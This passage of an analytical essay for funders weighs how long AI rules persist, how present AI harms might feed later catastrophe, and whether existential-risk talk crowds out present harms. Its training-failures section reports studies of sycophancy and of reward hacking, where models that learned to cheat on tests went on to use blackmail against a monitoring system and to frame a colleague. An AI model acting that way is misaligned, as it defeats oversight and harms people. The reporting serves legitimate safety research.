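The two rules had the same origin and went through the same mechanization. Factory owners had no use for long apprenticeships, but they wanted workers who couldn't quit. Protection for factory workers came mostly from new laws, such as the 1833 act that barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and sent inspectors to check. Someone estimating f for a rule that protects people from AI companies should therefore ask whether those companies would want to keep it. Their support wouldn't guarantee that the rule lasts. Peru's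 mine owners wanted the mita and still lost most of their conscripts, though those workers could escape by moving.

A more recent example is Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, under which a website is not legally the publisher of what other people post there. Congress was responding to a court case about an online bulletin board, before Google or Facebook existed. The Supreme Court struck down other parts of that law in 1997, but Section 230 survived and came to protect search engines and social networks with billions of users. Congress narrowed it in 2018 for sites that assist sex trafficking, but the central protection stayed.

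Section 230 lasted partly because its wording was general enough for judges to apply to new kinds of website, and partly because the companies it protected grew rich enough to defend it. But even when a law's wording stays the same, its application to a new technology can be unclear, and lawyers now dispute whether Section 230 covers AI. It protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the rule, have said that it shouldn't cover those replies. A company could argue that, at a user's request, its model recombines text written by others. The outcome could decide whether a teenager whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm has a legal case at all.

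Both examples are famous because parts of them lasted so long, so they can't show how often rules survive. The changes they went through were also slower or smaller than the one many forecasters expect. Industrialisation took several generations, which gave judges and legislators time to notice which rules no longer fitted. The internet changed what companies did but left elections, courts and paid work in place. Machines didn't take over judging, policing or lawmaking in either case. A funder can use these cases to think of ways a rule might survive or fail, but not to put a figure such as 50% on its chance of survival.

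### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is an ongoing test of how long laws last. Some of its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies were supposed to start meeting those duties in August 2026, or in August 2027 if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a medical device. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

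The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added a new rule and put it into effect within months, while delaying an older one for more than a year. One likely reason is that the ban affects a few products that hardly anyone will defend in public, whereas the high-risk duties require testing and paperwork from many companies.

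The ban is some evidence that early rules set the pattern for later ones, since it was easier to add to an existing law than to pass alone, while the postponement is some evidence that rules give way when they become inconvenient. A few months is too short to tell which tendency will matter more. The episode also shows a weakness in measuring persistence by what is on the statute book. By that measure, the AI Act has survived and grown, even though nobody yet has to comply with its rules on hiring software. The mita also stayed on the books long after most of the conscripts had stopped coming.

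A postponement also matters more on a short timeline. At the end of 2026, the hiring rules are still about a year away. Someone whose median estimate for the transition is 24 years away would see a 3% chance that it comes before the rules apply, while someone whose median is two years away would see a 29% chance. A funder supporting those rules should count no benefit before December 2027 and allow for the possibility that lawmakers postpone them again.

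## Tracing how harms from today's AI could feed later risks

The delay to the EU's hiring rules leaves job applicants exposed to biased software for another sixteen months. Some researchers think harms from today's AI also make a later catastrophe more likely, by weakening the institutions that would need to prevent it. Present failures may also be useful as evidence. For instance, a chatbot that flatters its users may reveal a training flaw that would matter far more in a more powerful system. If either claim is true, a present harm deserves more effort than its direct effects on victims justify.

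A short timeline can strengthen this case, because society has less time to recover. Suppose AI-generated lies damage public trust this year and the damage fades by 20% a year. About half of it would remain if the transition came in three years, but less than 1% if it came in 24. But some damage builds up slowly. If the median estimate for the transition is two years away, there is only an 18% chance that it takes more than five, so a harm that needs five years to weaken a government would probably come too late to matter. A funder therefore has to ask how a harm would lead to something worse, and how quickly.

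### Routes from present harms to catastrophe

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that the AI of 2022 could already be an existential risk factor, because it affects who holds power and what people believe. An existential risk factor, a term they take from Toby Ord, makes a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future more likely or leaves us less able to respond to one, though it need not cause one directly. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them into using nuclear or biological weapons.

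A race between countries to lead in AI might divert money from tackling other dangers and tempt developers to skimp on safety. Surveillance software could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Social media algorithms that favour angry posts may polarise voters, and politicians who refuse to compromise will struggle to pass laws on pandemics or climate change.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these routes as arrows on a diagram. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, which they treat as a tentative reason to study it first. But nobody has measured how strong these effects are, and one strong effect could matter more than five weak ones. They say that any ranking based on the diagram is speculative. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

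Harms might also combine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official sources riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

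One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the income and bargaining power that come with being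 needed. Similarly, states that live on oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less.

Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising. A government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. People as a whole could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

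Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or freedoms usually organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, with outcomes that differ between countries, instead of a smooth worldwide decline.

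This is a good reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment, but the examples also show its limits. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people, so anyone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously has a reason to support resistance early.

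*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the very beginning of this route. It used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. Some users asked the chatbot for word-for-word messages to send to romantic partners, and a few later regretted sending them. Severe cases of the most common problem, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it may partly reflect a change in who gave it.

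Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could spread such distortions through the economy if these teams outcompete people working alone, but did not measure this. Individual reliance on AI, such as letting a chatbot write love letters, is also far from humanity losing control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that permanent disempowerment also requires the loss of any realistic way to regain influence. It would be hard to tell how far disempowerment had gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, and that people might not detect the loss of control until they had given up authority.

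### From disinformation to a badly handled transition

A funder can check a proposed route from a present harm to a later risk by writing out each link and asking what evidence supports it. One proposed route is that AI-made disinformation will weaken institutions, which will then handle the transition to transformative AI badly.

AI can persuade people in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an experiment with about 77,000 participants in which conversations with AI models shifted agreement with political positions by 12 percentage points. In another, AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites research in which readers could not reliably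 tell AI-written election misinformation from authentic material. It also warns that propagandists could fill the web with false claims for AI assistants to find and repeat.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Getting people to see a false story often costs more than writing it, and people who see competing views may be harder to sway. These findings date from early 2026 or earlier, and models have improved since. But in one study, training with ten times as much computing power made a model only about 1.8 points more persuasive.

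AI can also correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell about 17 points more than the control group's in one experiment and about 13 points more in the other. So even if AI changes what millions of people believe, the overall effect on public knowledge could be good.

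The next step is that false content could weaken institutions. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which people who felt disinformed were less likely to follow COVID guidance, and a 2024 study in which people who thought disinformation was widespread became less satisfied with democracy. Both studies concern what people believe about disinformation, which may have little to do with how much of it they have seen. The 2024 study was about alarmist warnings, so a campaign that tells voters they can't trust anything online might cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent.

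There is very little evidence on whether weaker institutions would handle the transition badly. A divided legislature could plausibly be slow to pass an AI safety law, and people who distrust officials might ignore an emergency order. But distrust could also help if voters who distrusted AI companies demanded stricter rules.

### Multiplying the links

The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the links above it hold.

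| Link | Evidence | Chance | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made disinformation misleads large numbers of people | Strong in experiments, weak elsewhere | 40% | 40% |
| This seriously weakens public institutions | A little, mostly indirect | 30% | 12% |
| Weaker institutions handle the transition worse | Almost none | 30% | 3.6% |
| Worse handling causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened | None | 10% | 0.36% |

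None of the four links looks far-fetched, but the chance that all four hold is only about one in 280. Adding another step, such as companies using the disorder to block a safety law, would make the story more vivid but less likely. If that step had a 50% chance, the chance of the whole sequence would fall to about one in 560.

The result is also very sensitive to the guesses. Halving all four percentages reduces it to about 0.02%, and doubling them raises it to 5.8%, 256 times the lower figure. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which of these results is closest to the truth.

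A funder can check this answer against their own estimate of the total risk. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for an AI catastrophe this century was 0.1%. Someone who accepts that figure can't also believe that disinformation contributes 0.36%, so at least one of the links must be weaker than in the table. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% can accept the table, but disinformation would then account for less than a twenty-fifth of the risk.

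As in the case for strong longtermism, a tiny probability can dominate the calculation when the stakes are large enough. Suppose a project removes one ten-thousandth of all AI-made disinformation, the risk falls in proportion, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The project saves about 2,900 lives in expectation, or 180 with the halved percentages and 46,000 with the doubled ones. A small charity could use this method, which relies on four guesses, to claim that it does more good than a well-tested malaria programme. It is safer to report the chain separately from the measured benefits, and to base a grant on it only if someone has tested the weakest links.

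A harm may have several routes to catastrophe, so considering only one can understate the harm's importance. Ten separate routes like the one above would total about 3.5%. But the routes researchers describe tend to share links, especially the weakening of governments, so a funder who adds them up will count the same danger more than once. The funder should also subtract the reduction in risk from AI making governments or voters better informed.

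Another reply is that an unmeasured link may still be strong. That is true, and it would be a mistake to put zero in the table wherever nobody has done a study. Funding the study may make more sense. Research on whether distrustful countries pass worse AI laws would probably improve the estimate more than another experiment on whether chatbots can persuade people.

The same multiplication also weakens the case for worrying mainly about superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describe the objection that AI can destroy humanity only if a long series of conditions all hold. They answer that AI is already harmful and will grow more dangerous as it becomes more complex. But present harms don't show that the later conditions will hold. Someone who demands evidence for every link in the disinformation chain should also demand it for every step in an AI takeover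 scenario.

### What present failures reveal about training

A present failure can be useful evidence even if it would never cause anything worse. One example is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. Developers have long used such ratings in training, so a method that rewards approval can teach a model to please people in ways that harm them, which would be far more dangerous in a model that advises a government.

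Reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, may be a sign of worse behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a model 103 programming problems with faulty tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable increase in bad behaviour.

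So a regulator who hears that a coding assistant fakes its test results should treat this as more than a nuisance for programmers. But the experiment used one model and deliberately encouraged cheating, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary training has the same effect.

#### Whether the fixes carry over

Jose and Stastny also tested two ways to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. In one, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but on the other tests it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. In the other, they first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view in conversation, even when challenged, so a regulator who had only interviewed it would have concluded that the documents had worked.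 But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the treatment.

Even the successful fix has had mixed results. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of adding material about good behaviour earlier in training often did not last through later training.

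*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers set AI agents to work on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also improved results in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Methods tuned to a single test did not generalise, so a regulator who always uses the same test may encourage fixes that work only on that test.

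In a smaller trial, an AI agent used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. The trained version scored close to the released model on the same ten failures.

These findings show that a method can work again when someone reapplies it to a larger model, but not that a repaired model stays repaired through later training. The work by Korbak and colleagues suggests that it often won't. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that existing tests can measure. Success on these is much weaker evidence about the failures that worry safety researchers most, which a capable model could hide from its testers. A funder can therefore give work on sycophancy some credit for its lessons about later models, but should give more to projects that test their fixes on larger models and after further training.

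### Whether handling small failures prepares regulators for large ones

Practice in investigating present harms may be as valuable as the technical lessons. To investigate a chatbot that has encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, a regulator has to obtain the company's records, hire people who can test the model, and decide what would count as proof. It would need the same abilities to investigate a model that might help someone build a weapon. Some methods can also be used on both kinds of problem. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, which researchers have used on social harms and now apply to existential risk.

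The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that AI will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Research on fairness, for instance, grew quickly once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so we can't rely on getting useful warnings. Regulators who have spent years on chatbot cases, where the company could fix the product after someone complained, might also wrongly expect that every AI failure can be corrected afterward.

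There seems to be no direct evidence on how much of a regulator's skill would carry over. If a new team takes three years to become competent, the chance that the transition comes first is 65% if the median timeline is two years and 8% if it is 24 years. With the longer timeline, however, some of the staff will have left before anyone needs them. The argument from practice is therefore strongest for agencies that already have cases open and can learn from them this year.

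### Harms with no link to catastrophe

Some serious harms have no convincing route to a later disaster. If a man uses a nudification app to make fake nude pictures of a colleague and sends them round the office, she may lose her job and her peace of mind, but it is hard to see how this makes an AI takeover more likely. Funders who ranked harms by their contribution to catastrophe would put hers near the bottom.

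Her advocates would then have a strong incentive to invent a link. They might argue that fake pictures drive women out of politics, and that parliaments with fewer women write worse AI laws. An argument with enough steps can connect almost any harm to almost any disaster. It is therefore suspicious when people who have spent years on a cause conclude that it is also one of the best ways to reduce AI risk. The best project for protecting job applicants, for example, is very unlikely to also be the best for preventing extinction.

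But some overlap is real. Sycophancy and more dangerous kinds of misbehaviour may come from the same training methods, which would explain why research on one helps with the other. Serious accounts of these routes also don't link every present harm to every later risk. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen link surveillance to only one of their final risks. A sceptical funder can ask an advocate which present harms do not feed later risks, and whether the project would change if its main purpose were reducing catastrophe. If the advocate can't name any such harms and the project would not change, the funder should probably ignore the claimed link.

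The fairest way to use these arguments is to add the expected effect on later risk to the direct benefit for victims. A project that helps the woman in the office then keeps its full direct value. A donor may still choose another project that does more good overall, but that is a separate question from whether concern about future AI draws attention away from people like her. The calculation doesn't change what her employer and the app's maker owe her.

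Present-day harms matter for the sake of the people they hurt, so it is a serious mistake to count only their effect on later risk. Someone who reasoned that way might leave a harmful chatbot running to collect more data on sycophancy, even though researchers could learn from the conversations the company has already recorded. They might even welcome a scandal in which many teenagers were hurt, because public anger could lead to stronger laws.

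## Checking whether concern about future AI crowds out present harms

Many researchers who study the harms of today's AI think that talk of a future catastrophe makes those harms harder to fix, because it uses up the attention of the public, lawmakers and donors. Weight in this sense is a share of attention or money. Their claim is factual, so evidence can count for or against it however likely a catastrophe is.

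### What critics said in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, filling the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands.

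Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought hype about superhuman machines overshadowed them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and said that alarm about all-powerful machines helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes this passage and calls the editorial's dismissiveness little short of reckless. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors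 couldn't have had the expertise to rule out an AI disaster.

Price gives a good reason to pay attention to catastrophe, but doesn't establish whether that attention comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now. The critics also combine two claims, that the danger is imaginary and that worrying about it takes attention from present harms. Any attention taken from victims of biased software is wasted if the danger is imaginary, but taking some might be justified if it is real. So evidence for or against crowding out wouldn't show whether the fear is well founded.

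### What the charge predicts

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay from the same year, warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. If we include donors, the charge makes at least three predictions:

- People who hear about catastrophe will worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
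- Legislatures will pass fewer, weaker or later laws against present harms.
- Groups that work on present harms will receive less money.

Each prediction is a comparison with what would have happened if catastrophe had received less attention. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about AI one year, including 60 on present harms, and 300 the next, including 120 on present harms. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 60% to 40%. A critic could say that without the catastrophe stories there would have been 180 stories on present harms, while a defender could say there would have been only 80, because the catastrophe stories got editors interested in AI. Counting stories can't settle this, but an experiment with a control group can at least test the first prediction.

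### An experiment with 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. Two used only Americans, and the third was split evenly between Americans and Britons. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

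Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the difference between people who read the catastrophe headlines and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
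|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The figures in the last three rows should be negative if the headlines also distracted people from present harms, but only one is. People in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

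The one negative figure, −0.42, deserves some attention because it only just misses statistical significance. But the third experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement, didn't reproduce it. Judging by the p-value Hoes and Gilardi report, its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The impact question is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that many gave a high score to anything that sounded very bad.

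This is good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the other two predictions. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas a journalist or a legislator's adviser may hear about extinction every week for years. Participants could also give every risk the highest rating, while a committee with time for only one of two bills has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people to rank the risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms uses only the ratings.

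The researchers also asked about the importance of other issues in society, but the article doesn't report the answers, so it doesn't show whether fear of AI draws concern away from malaria or poverty. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems, which is about as much as the data can support.

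Nobody seems to have published a replication. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a book talk, but it examined how their views of existential risk changed, not whether they became less worried about anything else.

### The message that moved people least

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that fear of extinction is bad at getting people to act. We would expect the opposite if that fear were monopolising public attention. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and wanted to know how to build support for policies that would reduce it.

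In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

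The result is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for many of the researchers' own allies, who have spent years warning about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues weren't neutral, since they had already argued from psychology and earlier polls that concrete harms would work better. They also tested only three messages per theme, a sample small enough that one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

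A forced choice of this kind ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the extinction messages had no effect on people or just moved them less than the thought of losing their jobs. The test also didn't measure whether hearing one message weakens another. Still, voters who find extinction the least compelling of six themes probably aren't neglecting chatbots and jobs because of it, which makes one version of the distraction charge less plausible.

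The critics, however, were mostly complaining about legislators, executives and rich donors. A senator who has spent an hour with a famous AI scientist may react differently from someone answering an online survey.

### Laws, searches and grants

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the claim that concern about future AI crowds out present harms into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

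Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. This fits *Nature*'s accusation, but the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. Executives do dominate many discussions of AI policy. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy discussions about their industries, but they usually played down the risks.

On lawmaking, Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that future risks distract from present harms is largely unsupported. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

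Part of their case relies on a late 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance. Extinction risk from AI had been in the news since that spring, and Grunewald looked for signs that interest in present harms had dropped. Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen. In a simple statistical model, when searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, increased. Most topics showed no clear effect. Grunewald admitted that other influences could easily have distorted these results.

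Grants followed a similar pattern. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. But a foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 grant may reflect what Ford's staff thought before that spring.

The critics' best evidence was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk were related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international forums and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That is a sensible division of labour as long as those other bodies act. Otherwise, leaving bias and misinformation to them is a form of crowding out.

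Lawmakers have continued to pass laws on both future risks and present harms. In September 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later, he signed another that requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. The EU's delay to its rules on hiring software was a loss for job applicants, but compliance costs probably explain the delay better than fear of extinction does. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years, through an initiative called Humanity AI, for work on how AI affects jobs, schools and democracy.

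These examples refute the claim that present harms are being ignored, but they can't show how many laws and grants there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested. It contrasts the Zurich experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

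Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who sees AI as a normal technology, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the argument that concern about future AI distracts from present harms. He thought that neither public opinion nor policy had borne it out, and that since Biden's executive order on AI the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

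Better evidence would come from studying particular decisions. A researcher could ask grant officers which applications they turned down to fund AI safety instead, or compare how many discrimination cases an agency closed before and after it began working on catastrophic risk.

### Why attention can grow for both when a budget can't

Interest in AI can grow, so present and future harms can both gain attention at once, as they apparently did in 2023. A parent who reads about the risk of extinction from AI may become more likely to read about chatbots and teenagers, and may spend less time on unrelated news, such as sports, to do so.

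Lawmaking is less flexible. A single bill can cover many harms, as Biden's executive order did, but a committee has limited time, and a governing party may be willing to fight the technology industry only once before an election.

With a fixed budget, the trade-off is unavoidable. If a regulator moves investigators to new AI models, they can't work on hiring cases. An engineer's time is limited in the same way. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data may matter a great deal for present harms and do nothing about existential risk. The trade-off disappears only if concern about future AI brings new resources. If the legislature pays for three extra investigators, the regulator doesn't have to take anyone off hiring cases. A foundation that expects more money, as Coefficient Giving does, may be able to increase several budgets at once.

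Whether funding for AI safety crowds out work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to AI safety. If they would have given it to a group fighting biased algorithms, that group has lost $1 million. If they would have bought bednets, then at $4,000 per life saved, about 250 people will die who could have lived. If the money would have gone to personal spending, no cause has lost anything.

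AI ethics and AI safety researchers have argued almost entirely about the first possibility. A donor who cares about global health or farmed animals has more reason to investigate the second, but none of the evidence above is relevant to it.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Some researchers on both sides have called for an end to the dispute. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing present harms as well as extinction. The same year, a policy group that included Alondra Nelson, a former Biden adviser, said that present harms and uncertain future dangers both needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat. But people who agree that both problems matter can still compete over which one a law should address.

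Stix and Maas propose something more practical, which they call an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from constitutional law, and it means that people settle on a decision while leaving aside their disagreement about the reasons. Governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas suggest four areas where it might work for AI:

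- norms about publishing research that people could misuse;
- limits on military AI;
- protection of public debate against disinformation;
- protection of citizens against hidden manipulation by governments or companies.

One person might support a disinformation law to stop voters being misled at the next election, while another might support the same law because they think a society unable to agree on facts would handle advanced AI badly.

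Stix and Maas also give historical reasons to cooperate. Scientists who presented a united front against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have missed a chance to influence policy. These two examples can't show that unity explains the different outcomes, since the missile scientists also had good connections in government and among their Soviet counterparts.

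Trippenbach and colleagues have a similar plan for the public. They want campaigns to start with harms people already care about, such as teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and press for measures that would also guard against catastrophe: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. There is some reason to think this could work, because searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until those suicides reached the news in August 2025. They acknowledge that a campaign might win only age limits or parental controls and then stall. Families who joined could also fairly ask whether the campaign would keep working on chatbots if the broader safety measures became law first.

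Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposed agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. For example, a group that expects AGI in two years could easily lose interest in a law whose main rules start in three, while its partners still want it. They also acknowledge that an early agreement may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the partners agree only that companies should "develop AI responsibly", they have agreed on nothing that a court could enforce. Stix and Maas therefore recommend tying any agreement to specific measures, such as a certificate given only to products that pass named safety tests.

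Each side can also lose some of its other allies by cooperating. Some people in AI safety complain that politicians who dislike campaigns against bias now distrust anything with "safety" in its name. Some AI ethics researchers don't want to lend credibility to predictions they regard as advertising for AI companies.

Even a very specific law would leave the two camps disputing how to divide staff. Both could support requiring an agency to test powerful models before release, but the agency would then have to decide how many testers should look for racial bias and how many should check whether the model helps people build weapons. Legislators could prevent some of that dispute by writing funding for two separate teams into the law.

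## Dividing money and effort

A legislature can pay for two teams, but most funders have to divide a fixed sum. The foundation in the earlier example must choose among malaria drugs, deworming and a law against cages, and it may wonder whether to fund work on AI instead of all three. The calculations below cover only money and staff that a funder has no existing duty to use in a particular way.

### Adding the cage law to the comparison

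In the earlier comparison, the fast programme gave 5 units of benefit at once and the slow one gave 1 unit a year for 20 years. Suppose the cage law costs the same and gives half a unit a year for 20 years, after allowing for the chance that the campaign fails. With probability p, the law carries over into the next regime and then does 1.5 times as much good each year (f = 1.5), perhaps because there are more hens to protect. Otherwise it becomes worthless at the transition.

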